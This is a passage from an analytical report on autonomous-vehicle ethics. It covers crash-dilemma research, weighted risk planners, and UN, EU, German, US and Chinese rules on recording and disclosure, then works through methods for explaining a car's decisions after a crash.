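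That test shifts attention from the swerve to the car's earlier speed. In the imagined crash, the car passed a parked van at 12 m/s, and at 9 m/s it would have stopped before reaching the child. A reviewer would ask why it was going that fast, and might never need to compare the child's life with the cyclist's. This seems to me the most useful idea in either document, though it leaves open what counts as a "reasonable" earlier action. A car that slowed to walking pace beside every parked van would avoid many dilemmas but would be too slow to be much use as transport.

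### The Moral Machine

Much of the public discussion has instead concerned unavoidable crashes in which the car's course determines who dies. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, presented such choices to the public. Hölzer recounts that it collected 40 million responses, in ten languages, from people in 233 countries and territories. In one dilemma that Reed and colleagues reproduce, participants choose what a car should do when its brakes fail. If it carries on, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside.

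The experiment showed that preferences varied between cultures, but its critics doubt that these preferences should guide anyone who builds or regulates cars. Reed and colleagues report the criticism that it narrowed the debate to imaginary or extremely unlikely situations, at the expense of wider ethical concerns. Participants also had information that a car lacks. They were given certain outcomes, whereas a car's planning software works with probabilities. According to Hölzer, current systems also cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, or always count the people in front of them.

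The design may have shaped the answers too, because participants had to favour one side. Bigman and Gray ran a much smaller study, with fewer than 1,000 participants, in which people could choose to treat both sides equally. The share who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. The result for saving the larger group is disputed. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose 2025 book Hölzer reviews, report that 81.6% still wanted to save as many lives as possible and 17.9% chose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and thinks they swapped the two figures. If he is right, the book loses much of its evidence for what Paulo and Kirchmair consider its most important finding.

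Paulo and Kirchmair defend simplified dilemmas as a way to isolate a moral question that real crashes would obscure. That is a fair defence of the thought experiment, and the worked example above simplifies in the same way, but it's a weaker defence of using the answers to specify how cars should behave. Hölzer argues that cars should brake by default in a crash instead of taking evasive action. An outsider could check that rule without knowing any moral philosophy. However, a car that always braked would have some collisions it could have avoided by swerving into an empty lane. An exception could allow those swerves, but it would need checking too.

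Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the psychologists behind the Moral Machine, later chaired the European expert group. The group's report says that dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine are not the most urgent ethical issue in the safety of self-driving vehicles.

### Writing the trade-off into a planner

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) tried to turn principles of this kind into working software. Their planner generates many possible paths and estimates each road user's risk on each one. It sorts the paths into classes by whether they are valid, which requires, among other things, that risk stay below a maximum acceptable level. From the best available class, it picks the path with the best combined score for risk, comfort and progress. If no path is valid, it considers only risk. It then repeats the process for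 the next moment.

The harm estimate comes from American crash data and depends on speed, mass, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. It takes no account of age or gender. The cost of risk for each path is then

*J* = *w*_B·*B* + *w*_E·*E* + *w*_M·*M* − *w*_B·*R*

where each *w* is a weight that someone has to choose. *B* is the average risk per road user, and *E* is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. *M* is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, regardless of how likely it is, raised to a power γ of at least 1. The last term, *R*, reduces the weight of a person's risk if they are responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule.

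With every weight set to 1 and responsibility left out, the figures in the table give a *B* + *E* of 0.100 for braking and 0.123 for swerving, which favors braking. For the term for the greatest harm, suppose that the worst possible collision has a severity of 0.4 if the car brakes, because it might hit the child, and 0.3 if it swerves. With γ = 2, the totals are 0.260 for braking and 0.213 for swerving, so the car swerves. With γ = 4, they are 0.126 and 0.131, so it brakes.

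The exponent alone determines who is put in danger. Under either setting, a company could truthfully tell the public that its cars give priority to the worst-off. "Worst-off" is ambiguous here, because the child has the most to lose from a collision if the car brakes, while the cyclist has the highest expected harm if it swerves.

The responsibility term could matter even more. If the planner treated the child's stepping out from behind the van as a violation, it would give the child's safety less weight. Geisslinger and colleagues never let that weight fall to zero, and they acknowledge that software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from someone running for their life. They leave the size of the reduction to further research and the choice of weights to social consensus.

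Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish version that protected only the car. The highest risks to the car were similar under both planners, but the highest risks to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were significantly lower under the ethical one. The total harm from simulated injuries to third parties was about the same, which the researchers attribute to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The lower risks therefore partly reflect the planner's success by its own measure. The other road users in the simulation also did not react to the car, and the tests left out responsibility.

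Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) published a reply to the planner, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) summarise one objection from the wider debate, that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these may directly conflict in certain scenarios. They also object that the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A car may know that it can safely cut in front of a slower vehicle from the blind spot, but the other driver, who hasn't seen it coming, faces more uncertainty.

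Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios with planners that minimised the car's own risk (selfish), other people's risk (altruistic), or an average of the two. Compared with the selfish planner, the averaging planner raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the car. In one scenario, the car turned left at a junction ahead of approaching traffic under the selfish planner, but waited under the other two. Both were ordinary manoeuvres, and crash statistics would not record the difference. In these simulations too, nobody reacts to the car, and the researchers set other people's uncertainty by hand because good models of it don't yet exist.

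### Before deployment and after a crash

Before a company deploys a driving policy, reviewers need to judge whether its rule is acceptable. They would want to see the weights, the exponent and the maximum acceptable risk, and then run the planner through thousands of scenarios to find out which groups regularly fare worse. The public should have a say, since no engineering fact determines how much risk to a cyclist is acceptable to protect a child. Reed and colleagues found broad support for protecting all road users equally. That finding isn't enough to determine a formula, because equal protection could mean counting everyone's risk the same or giving everyone the same level of risk. The German Ethics Commission wanted a suitably qualified independent body to review guidance on how companies program automated vehicles.

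An end-to-end model has no written trade-off to inspect, so a reviewer would have to infer one from how the car behaves in test scenarios. This makes oversight before deployment harder but also more important, because the company itself may not know what trade-off its network has learned.

Reviewers who examine a single decision afterwards check whether the car applied the policy properly. The car may have followed an approved rule and still hit a cyclist because its perception system placed her two metres from where she was. Changing the rule would not fix that error. The car may also have missed her through luck, under a rule no reviewer would have approved. The European expert group recommended recording and reviewing the outcomes of dilemmas and other critical situations, including ones identified only later, so that developers can update the software. The German commission thought an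 independent public agency should process the lessons.

Principle 6 of the British draft, on disproportionate risk to any group of road users, applies mainly before deployment. As long as British fleets are too small for their collision figures to prove much, officials who want to apply the principle will have to examine how a vehicle trades one person's risk against another's, but the draft does not require companies to disclose this.

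## What must vehicles record and manufacturers disclose?

Other rules already require companies to record and report a good deal, mostly about what a vehicle did and how safe it is in general. Researchers working with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) used a story to find out what the public would want to know after a crash. In the story, an empty self-driving vehicle hits a girl named Molly, and there are no eyewitnesses. The researchers asked what should happen next.

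According to ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), the Autonomous Drivers Alliance and the Technical University of Munich devised the "Molly problem" as a counterpoint to trolley problems like those in the Moral Machine. They deliberately gave few details so that people would think about the many ways the crash in the problem could happen. ITU's *"The Molly Problem" at a glance* explains that the answers would help identify the data that safety rules should require.

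### What the public wanted to know

The organisers of a 2020 panel discussion circulated a survey beforehand and had 300 responses by the day of the event, according to AI for Good's *Self-driving cars*. People who answer a survey about an AI event are probably more interested in the subject than most, so the results are at best a rough guide to public opinion. *AGI Road Safety* (Balcombe, 2022) gives the detailed figures. Bryn Balcombe founded the Alliance and chaired the ITU's group on AI for driving.

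Nearly all respondents expected the vehicle to behave as a decent driver would. They said it should detect that it had hit something (97%), stop (94%), warn other road users (97%) and alert the emergency services (94%). The survey then asked what the software should be able to recall. The table adds the data that each answer would require.

| What the software should recall | Share who expected it | Data needed |
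|---|---|---|
| Time of the collision | 99% | A clock reading at the moment of contact |
| Location | 99% | A satellite position or a match to the car's map |
| Speed at the point of collision | 98% | A speed reading at contact |
| When it identified the risk of a collision | 93% | Time-stamped output from prediction or planning |
| Whether it detected Molly, and when | 96% for each | A time-stamped list of detected objects |
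| Whether it detected her as a human, and when | 91% and 90% | The type it assigned to each object, over time |
| Whether it took mitigating action, when, and what | 98%, 97% and 96% | Time-stamped braking and steering commands |
| Similar information about near misses | 88% | All of the above, and a trigger that works without contact |

Asked whether the law should ban software that lacks this ability from driving, 73% said yes, 12% said no and 15% were unsure.

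Balcombe presents these answers as demand for "explainable AI", but almost all of them are requests for traceability. None of the questions in his presentation is about why the car took one action rather than another, so the results can't show whether people care less about reasons than about records.

The ITU's report also covers a more careful study by some of the same researchers, who recruited 1,138 US residents online and analysed the answers of the 612 who had understood the scenario. A driverless vehicle could stay in its lane, with a 0.2% risk of killing five road workers, or change lanes, with a 1% risk of killing one. The expected number of deaths is the same either way. When the researchers said nothing about what the vehicle would do after a crash, 61% of participants chose the lane change. This rose to 72% when participants were told that the vehicle would register only a crash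 with the single worker, after which it would stop, call the police and record the scene. It fell to 48% when they were told that the vehicle would register only a crash with the five.

The victims died whether or not the vehicle registered the crash, so people seem to value a proper response for its own sake. The study doesn't show how much of that value comes from the recording, because the vehicle either did all three things or none of them.

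### What older recorders store

Most new cars carry an event data recorder, a device that saves a few seconds of data around a crash. It typically stores speed, throttle, braking, impact force, and seat belt and airbag status. It was designed with the people inside the car in mind, so it provides poor evidence about a collision with a child.

Under UN Regulation 160, which covers these recorders, one of the triggers is a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. If the car in the imagined crash weighs 1,800 kg and hits a 30 kg child at 7 m/s, the impact slows the car by only about 0.4 km/h. Hard braking slows it by another 4.3 km/h in the same interval, so the total is under 5 km/h. The recorder may therefore save nothing unless something else triggers it, such as a bonnet that springs up to protect pedestrians.

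Even a recorder that triggered would omit two of the facts that Molly's respondents wanted most. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) summarises a proposed amendment under which the regulation would not cover location, the date and time of an event, or anything that identifies the vehicle or its users.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, requires a separate recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), in cars with an automated lane-keeping system. Such a system drives on motorways while a person sits ready to take over. The DSSAD records when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a severe failure. In 2020 Balcombe complained that such devices revealed little more than whether a human or the system was in control.

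The regulation would not apply to Molly's car, which had nobody in it. Even if it did, the recorder's time stamps need to be accurate only to within a second, and the imagined crash lasts little more than a second from the child's appearance to the impact. The entries therefore could not show whether the car recognised her before or after it began to brake. They would not mention her anyway, because the regulation does not require a list of detected objects.

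In September 2020, the ITU presented the Molly problem to the UN working party on automated vehicles and suggested that both kinds of recorder should collect more data (ITU, 2020).

### The new UN regulation

The UN's new regulation on automated driving systems goes much further. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises April 2026 guidance on the regulation's recorder, the DSSAD. The recorder logs time-stamped events such as activation, departures from the operational design domain, and fallback responses (what the system does when it can't continue normally). Around a trigger such as a collision, it also saves continuous motion and sensor data.

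In February 2026 the UN group on recorders approved definitions for "detected objects" after the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK made a proposal on them. The UK was thus helping to settle what these vehicles must record about the people around them. A few months later it published safety principles that leave out explainability.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April correction to the draft under which vehicles must also record camera images from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it. A car travelling at 12 m/s covers 84 m in seven seconds. From the images, an investigator could see the parked van, the child and the cyclist, and judge whether the car was going too fast for that street. If the images showed the child at the edge of the van while the object list still contained only a van, the investigator would know that the car's perception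 had failed.

Near misses are the main gap in recording. If the car in the imagined street had been travelling at 9 m/s, it would have stopped in time, and a recorder triggered only by a collision would not have saved the event. One solution is to trigger the recorder based on the time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. When the child appears 12 m ahead of the slower car, the time to collision is 1.3 seconds. A trigger set at 1.5 seconds, for example, would save the near miss, but it would also save some harmless moments in heavy traffic.

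Documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs show that the European Commission proposed a trigger of this kind in November 2025 and that the trade associations for carmakers and parts suppliers submitted a position paper on it. The recorder group left near misses to a second phase. According to its notes from March 2026, the concepts and what near-miss data would contribute to safety still needed clarification.

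The regulation covers much more than the recorder. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a framework built around a safety case and a safety management system, meaning the manufacturer's procedures for finding and controlling risks. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer must support its safety case with simulation, track tests and tests on real roads, then monitor and report on its vehicles in use.

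A safety case is an argument about a type of vehicle. It could establish that a car very rarely hits pedestrians without explaining why it hit Molly. In-service reports come closer to an explanation because they concern actual events, and a manufacturer that takes its safety management system seriously will want to know what caused those events. But a duty to report an event is weaker than a duty to explain the vehicle's decision.

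### Whether it is in force

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes the rules, adopted them on 24 June 2026, but they were not yet law. Most news coverage said that the UN had adopted them. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in the Korea Herald, describes two votes on identical requirements, one under each of two treaties.

The first treaty dates from 1958 and has 62 parties, including Britain, the EU's members and Japan. A vehicle approved in one of these countries can be sold in the others without further checks. United Nations (2026), the formal notice of the draft, gives the parties six months from 30 July 2026 to object. UN Regulation 185 will count as adopted and enter into force on or about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties (at least 13) object. That looks very unlikely, since the vote was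 unanimous. Individual countries can still decline to apply the regulation.

The second treaty, from 1998, includes the United States, Canada and China but does not require members to recognise each other's approvals. Its rules take effect in a country only when that country writes them into its own law, as Connected Automated Driving notes in *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. When NHTSA (2026) asked the public about the draft in January, it was still considering how the draft might relate to any American rules.

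### What the record leaves unanswered

Suppose the car in the imagined crash carried the new recorder and the recorder worked properly. The record shows that the car detected the child late, detected the cyclist in good time, and braked in its lane. An investigator could use this record to answer most of the questions in the Molly survey.

The parents still could not find out why the car didn't swerve. The images, objects and brake readings would be the same whether the reason was the cyclist, a rule against crossing the centre line, or a planner that never generated the swerving path. To tell these reasons apart in a modular system, the investigator would need the paths the planner considered, the score it gave each one, and any veto by a separate safety layer. The summaries of the UN recorder mention none of these.

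The record also would not show why perception was late. The images might suggest it was because the child's coat was the same colour as the van, but that guess could be wrong, and an engineer who acted on it might fix the wrong thing.

End-to-end models create another difficulty because some facts the public wants may not exist in a readable form. There may be no moment when the network "identified the risk" and no "human" label. If the developer has trained the network to produce a list of objects, the recorder can store it, but the plan may not have depended on that list alone, as with Waymo's model. Storing every internal value would produce an enormous file without showing which values mattered.

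The ITU's report raises the problem when it discusses the European expert group's advice on changing traffic rules. It says it is hard to know whether the rules need to change without a deeper understanding of why the car hit Molly. That understanding would have to come from analysis after the event, and the record provides only some of the material for that analysis.

### What other laws require

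EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer must show the approval authority how its safety concept and safety management work. It must also record events such as emergency manoeuvres and report safety-relevant occurrences once vehicles are in use. The regulation also contains two ethical rules. When a risk to one life or another is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. The system also must not put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside.

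The second rule would outlaw the selfish planner, but a record of one swerve could not show that the vehicle used one. To enforce the rule, an authority would have to inspect the planner or test it in many scenarios.

Under Article 2, most of the EU's AI Act does not directly apply to type-approved vehicles. Instead, when the Commission writes future vehicle rules, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include record-keeping and transparency. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on AI, but only for uses on a separate list, such as recruitment and credit scoring. That list does not cover driving a car, and although it includes AI that helps to manage road traffic, Article 86 specifically excludes that category.

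Data-protection law is more promising because it alone may give an individual a right to reasons. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. A complex formula would not be enough, though it might be enough to tell her how much different data about her would have changed the outcome.

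That is close to what the parents want, since they are asking whether the car would have acted differently in different circumstances. But there are obstacles to using the ruling after a crash. The right covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A choice between braking and swerving certainly had a significant effect on the child, but lawmakers had decisions such as refusing credit in mind, and the ruling doesn't settle whether a manoeuvre counts. The car must also have processed her personal data. Camera images in which she is identifiable would qualify, but a moving box labelled "pedestrian" might not.

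Even if she overcame those obstacles, the right concerns the use of her own data. The parents want to know what difference someone else, the cyclist, made. British courts can take account of the ruling, but it does not bind them.

German law is the most specific about when to record. The Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires the keeper of a driverless vehicle to store thirteen kinds of data, including position, speed, acceleration, weather conditions and commands from outside. The keeper must do so in accidents and near misses, and whenever the vehicle makes an unplanned lane change or swerve. The UN has put off requiring near-miss data. The thirteen kinds do not include detected objects, so the data would show that the car swerved but not what it had detected. The Act also requires the system to give human life the highest priority and, like the EU regulation, forbids it to weigh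 lives by personal characteristics.

The United States relies on crash reports. NHTSA first ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving in 2021, and a looser version of the order took effect in June 2025. A company has five days to report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies fill in a form with facts such as speed, weather and road type, and a short narrative. The narrative may include a reason, but the order doesn't require one or provide a way to test it.

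China has required recorders in vehicles with automated driving systems since January 2026, under the national standard GB 44497-2024. 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* on the state-run website China.org.cn, writes that by June officials had finished drafting a broader mandatory standard for automated driving systems, which was awaiting approval. The draft sets minimum safety levels and standard test scenarios, and strengthens training and information for users.

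| Law | Data about events? | A general argument for safety? | Reasons for a particular decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 (expected January 2027) | Yes | Yes, a safety case | No general duty |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | Yes | No general duty |
| EU AI Act | Only through future vehicle rules | Only through future vehicle rules | No, since Article 86 does not cover driving |
| EU data-protection law | Personal data, on request | No | Possibly, if a manoeuvre counts as an automated decision about the person |
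| German Road Traffic Act | Yes, including near misses | Yes, through the approval process | No |
| US crash-reporting order (2025 version) | Yes, in crash reports | No | No |
| Chinese national standards | Yes | Mainly tests, in the standard awaiting approval in June 2026 | No general duty |

### Standards that ask for reasons

Two proposals from robotics go further than these laws. IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, grades the transparency of autonomous systems from 0 (none) to 5. Each system gets a separate grade for each audience, including users, the wider public, certification bodies, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

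For users, level 1 requires little more than a good manual. At level 3, users can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4 they can also ask what it would do in a given situation. At level 5, the system explains itself continuously and adapts to the user's needs. For investigators, the lower levels cover whether the vehicle has a recorder and whether that recorder follows a common standard. The upper levels add the system's decisions and the reasons for them.

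On that scale, the new UN recorder would score high for recording events but low for explaining them. The standard doesn't set the level a self-driving car ought to reach, so a regulator who adopted it would still have to choose one. It also can't guarantee that the reasons a car gives are true. A car could display "I stopped for a pedestrian" whenever a pedestrian was nearby, even if something else had made it stop.

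Alan Winfield, a roboticist who led the work on IEEE 7001, had already proposed an "ethical black box" with the computer scientist Marina Jirotka in 2017. They argued that every robot and autonomous system should carry a recorder, like an aircraft's flight recorder, that continuously stores what the system senses and relevant data about its internal state. The box is "ethical" because it supports accountability, and it makes no moral judgments itself.

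An aircraft recorder stores instrument readings and the crew's voices, and the crew often say what they are doing and why. A driverless car has no such conversation to record, but in a modular car the recorder could store the planner's candidate paths and scores as a fair substitute. In an end-to-end car, it could store the inputs and the exact software version so that someone could investigate the decision later. Either approach would require more storage than the UN's recorder and expose much more of the company's design.

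### Who may read the record

The most useful records are also the most intrusive. Fourteen seconds of video from several cameras may show the faces and number plates of people uninvolved in the crash, and recording near misses as well would capture many more of them. Event data recorders avoid this problem by omitting the time, the place and the vehicle's identity. That makes sense for a private car, whose movements reveal how its owner lives. An empty robotaxi has no driver to protect, but people on the pavement still have an interest in their privacy.

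One reasonable compromise is to record a lot of data and restrict access to it. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, says the recorder must keep data for a defined period, let authorised parties retrieve it in a secure standard format, and protect it against tampering. The retention period matters because an injured person may take months to find a lawyer. For cars that a human can take over, Germany normally limits retention to six months, or three years if the car was in an accident.

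Ownership rules can also make it harder for injured people to get crash data. Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, data in an event data recorder belongs to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent, a court order or another legal exception to obtain it. Congress wanted to protect motorists from insurers and the police, but when a robotaxi company owns the car, the same rule lets the company withhold data from a person its car has injured. German law gives injured people more help when the automated car has a human driver who must be ready to take over. The car's keeper must arrange for third parties to receive the data if they need it for a legal claim.

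Companies also have a legitimate interest in secrecy. A competitor could learn a good deal about how a planner works from its scores, and in its report the ITU expects some developers to resist sharing data for this reason. The US crash-reporting order lets companies ask NHTSA to keep certain details confidential, including the narrative, the part most likely to contain an explanation. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling offers a better model. Under it, a company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the individual may see.

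Access to data from the UN's recorder is still unsettled. The regulation's drafters wanted the data to be "readily accessible", and in May 2026 the recorder group was planning a document to explain what that means and how access should work. Access will also depend on national laws, including the powers to demand information in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. If only the police and the approval authorities can read the record, Molly's parents will have to rely on one of them to find out what it contains.

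## How can an explanation of a driving decision be produced?

Whoever obtains a vehicle's record still has to turn it into an explanation. Some methods need only the stored data, and some need a working copy of the driving software. Others work only if the developer planned for them when designing the car. Different methods also suit different questions, so an investigator who wanted to know why the car hit the child would probably use several.

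### Tracing the records

In a modular car, the obvious method is to work backwards through the log. The investigator starts at the moment the brakes took effect and looks up the planner's output just before it, then the list of objects the planner was working from, and then the camera and lidar data that perception turned into that list. At each stage, the investigator compares the input with the output, and the fault lies in the stage that produced bad output from good input.

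Suppose the log of the imagined crash contains these entries, timed from when the child came into view.

| Time | Stage | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | Sensors | Child's head and shoulder at the edge of the van, 12 m ahead |
| 0.10 s | Perception | One object: van |
| 0.50 s | Perception | Two objects: van, pedestrian |
| 0.55 s | Planning | Brake hard in lane |
| 0.60 s | Control | Brakes take effect |

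The child was in the sensor data from the start, and planning and control together took only 0.1 seconds. The perception software caused a 0.4-second delay by classifying the child as part of the van. The investigator can then run the same version of that software on the stored images. If the mistake recurs, the fault is in the network. If the software now labels the child promptly, the car's computer may have been overloaded at the time, which needs a different repair.

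Tracing can miss a fault in a stage that nobody thinks to check, such as localisation, which works out where the car is on its map. A car that placed itself on the wrong street might look up the wrong speed limit, and every later stage would look normal. Omeiza and Kunze found little research on explaining this stage. They suggest continuously sending the position error to a control centre, where an alarm could prompt staff to have the car park safely before the error caused an accident.

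A trace also can't show whether the delay made any difference to the outcome.

### Putting the record into words

A log like this is no use to the child's parents until somebody translates it into plain language. Researchers tried to automate that translation in SAX (Sense-Assess-eXplain), a project led from Oxford that contributed to the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems. According to York, they recorded a research vehicle's sensor data in a city while an expert driver thought aloud. They used the driver's commentary to work out what a good explanation should contain, then generated explanations automatically from driving data.

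The explanations come from a tree whose branches combine road rules, observations and actions. The branch that matches what the car did explains why it took that action. In the imagined crash, the explanation might be "The car braked because a pedestrian was in its lane." Comparing that branch with one that ends in a different action explains why the car did not take the other action, such as "The car did not change lanes because a cyclist was approaching."

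The observations can include risk as well as distance. Omeiza and Kunze give the example of a car turning across the paths of two others. The nearer one will have passed before the turning car arrives, so its risk score is falling. The farther one is on course to reach the crossing point at the same time as the turning car, so an explanation should mention that one.

To explain a car's actions, Omeiza trained a tree-based model to predict the action from the recorded scene, then generated a sentence from the features behind the prediction. In testing, the model predicted the right action 75% of the time, and did better on stopping and moving. Anyone can inspect such a tree, which helps an auditor. But the tree is separate from the car's planner, and the sentence describes how the tree reached its prediction. If the planner stayed in lane because of a rule against crossing the centre line,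 the explanation from a tree trained on many streets with oncoming traffic might still name a cyclist as the reason.

### Checking conduct against a rule

An explanation can also measure what the car did against a written rule, without examining the planner's inner workings. The best-known set of rules for this is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care, partly because "if an autonomous vehicle kills someone, we need to know the reason".

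The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model starts from five common-sense rules. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take right of way that others haven't given. A driver should also be careful where visibility is limited, and should avoid an accident whenever they can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance:

*d* = max(0, *v*_r·ρ + ½*a*·ρ² + (*v*_r + *a*·ρ)²/(2*b*_min) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_max))

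Here *v*_r and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes at *b*_max. The rear car accelerates at *a* for the ρ seconds it takes to respond, then brakes at only *b*_min. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

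With both cars at 20 m/s (45 mph), ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*_min = 4 m/s² and *b*_max = 8 m/s², *d* is 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25, or about 40.4 m. If the rear car's log shows a gap of 30 m, the car was too close. It had half a second to respond and then had to brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap was safe again. An investigator can check the gap and the braking without knowing anything about the software.

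The verdict depends on the parameters. If the company could claim a *b*_min of 6 m/s², the safe distance would fall to 22 m, and the 30 m gap would be long enough. If the rear car had to assume that the front car might stop instantly, the distance would rise to 65.4 m, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulation should set these values because they determine what each driver may assume about the others.

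Other researchers have made the rules more precise. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs, to show that cars following the model do not collide lengthwise. The proof does not cover sideways movement. The project also derived monitors from the model to compare it with how cars behave in simulation. A similar monitor could check a crash log and mark when the car first broke a rule. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) reads the rules as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. An explanation should distinguish what the car had to do from what it was allowed to do, because permission is a weaker defence.

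The rule about limited visibility applies to the child and the van, but the one about following distance doesn't. Suppose a regulator implemented the visibility rule by requiring cars to be able to stop before any place where a pedestrian could suddenly appear. With half a second to respond and braking of 8 m/s², a car 12 m from the edge of the van could go no faster than 10.4 m/s (23 mph). The car was doing 12 m/s, so it would have broken the rule before the child was visible. The rule on avoidable accidents would not have required the car to swerve, because that would have caused another accident with the cyclist.

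### When rules conflict

Driving rules often conflict, and explaining a decision then requires identifying which rule was overridden. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used for this at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule assigns every possible outcome a violation score, with zero meaning full compliance. The score for a speed limit might be the time spent above it, and the score for hitting people might be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. A rulebook ranks the rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

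In one example, a car can't stop before an obstacle in its lane, but can avoid it by crossing a double line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. In another, a vehicle is coming the other way. The rulebook now puts avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions that someone else caused, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

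The table applies that ranking to the imagined crash, with invented scores.

| Rule, highest first | Braking | Swerving |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions that are the car's fault | 0 | 0.4 |
| Avoid collisions that are someone else's fault | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay on the correct side of the road | 0 | 1 |

The car brakes, and the explanation is that swerving would have violated the highest rule. An outsider can see that reason in the table and object to it, since braking does more harm here and the car chooses it only because the company would not be to blame. The choice also depends on who is at fault. If the car was at fault for passing the van too fast, its collision with the child also belongs in the top row. Braking then scores 0.5 on that rule against 0.4 for swerving, so the car should swerve.

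Censi and colleagues think national regulations should ideally set such priorities after public debate. They also allow a rulebook to leave some rules unranked, which lets developers decide the details. If nobody has ranked keeping clear of an obstacle against staying in lane, for instance, the rulebook alone cannot be used to explain why the car squeezed past a parked lorry instead of crossing the line. The reason would be in the developer's own refinements.

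Both approaches explain a car's conduct by comparing it with rules, not by describing a learned planner's inner process. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed their model to work with any implementation, and Censi and colleagues define behaviour by outcomes people can observe from outside. In nuTonomy's cars, the planner searched for the path that broke the rules least, so the ranking also caused the choice. If a company uses a rulebook only to assess a neural network's driving afterwards, the ranking offers a justification for the choice but did not cause it.

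### Replaying the event with one factor changed

Counterfactual replay means running a recorded event again with one factor changed, to see whether the outcome changes. It is the most direct way to test a claim about causes. The investigator needs the recorded scene, the exact version of the software and a simulator. Simple questions, such as when the car began to brake, require only arithmetic.

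In the log above, the car reacted after 0.6 seconds, when it had travelled 7.2 m and was 4.8 m from the child. Braking at 8 m/s² over that distance leaves an impact speed of √(12² − 2 × 8 × 4.8), or 8.2 m/s (18 mph). The investigator then changes only the time at which the perception system labels the child, from 0.5 seconds to 0.1. The car now reacts after 0.2 seconds, having travelled 2.4 m, and needs another 9 m to stop, so it stops 0.6 m short of the child.

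| Replay | Starts braking after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.6 s | Hits the child at 8.2 m/s |
| Child labelled promptly | 0.2 s | Stops in 11.4 m, 0.6 m short of the child |
| Human driver | 1.1 s | Hits the child at 12 m/s |
| As recorded, but travelling at 9 m/s | 0.6 s | Stops in 10.5 m, 1.5 m short of the child |

The human driver reaches the child after one second, before starting to brake. The car did much better, hitting the child with less than half the energy, but it would not have hit the child at all without an avoidable fault. A comparison of outcomes, like the one Waymo offered after the Santa Monica crash, would still count this as a success for automation. Unless someone runs the replay, the company may never fix the fault, and the next child who steps out from behind a van will face the same delay.

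The last row shows that the speed was as necessary to the crash as the late label. More replays cannot determine which deserves the blame. The company might call the crash a perception error, and the parents might call it speeding. Somebody has to decide how fast a careful driver would pass a parked van before choosing between them.

Replay can also show why the car didn't swerve, which the recorder could not. The investigator removes the cyclist and runs the planner again. If the car now moves into the empty lane, the cyclist was the reason it had stayed in its own. If it still brakes in its lane, the cyclist may have been irrelevant, but this isn't proof. The cyclist and a rule against crossing the centre line might each have been enough to keep the car in its lane, so removing only one would change nothing. The investigator would have to remove each separately and then both together. With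 ten possible factors, there are 1,024 combinations to try.

### Simulating many alternatives

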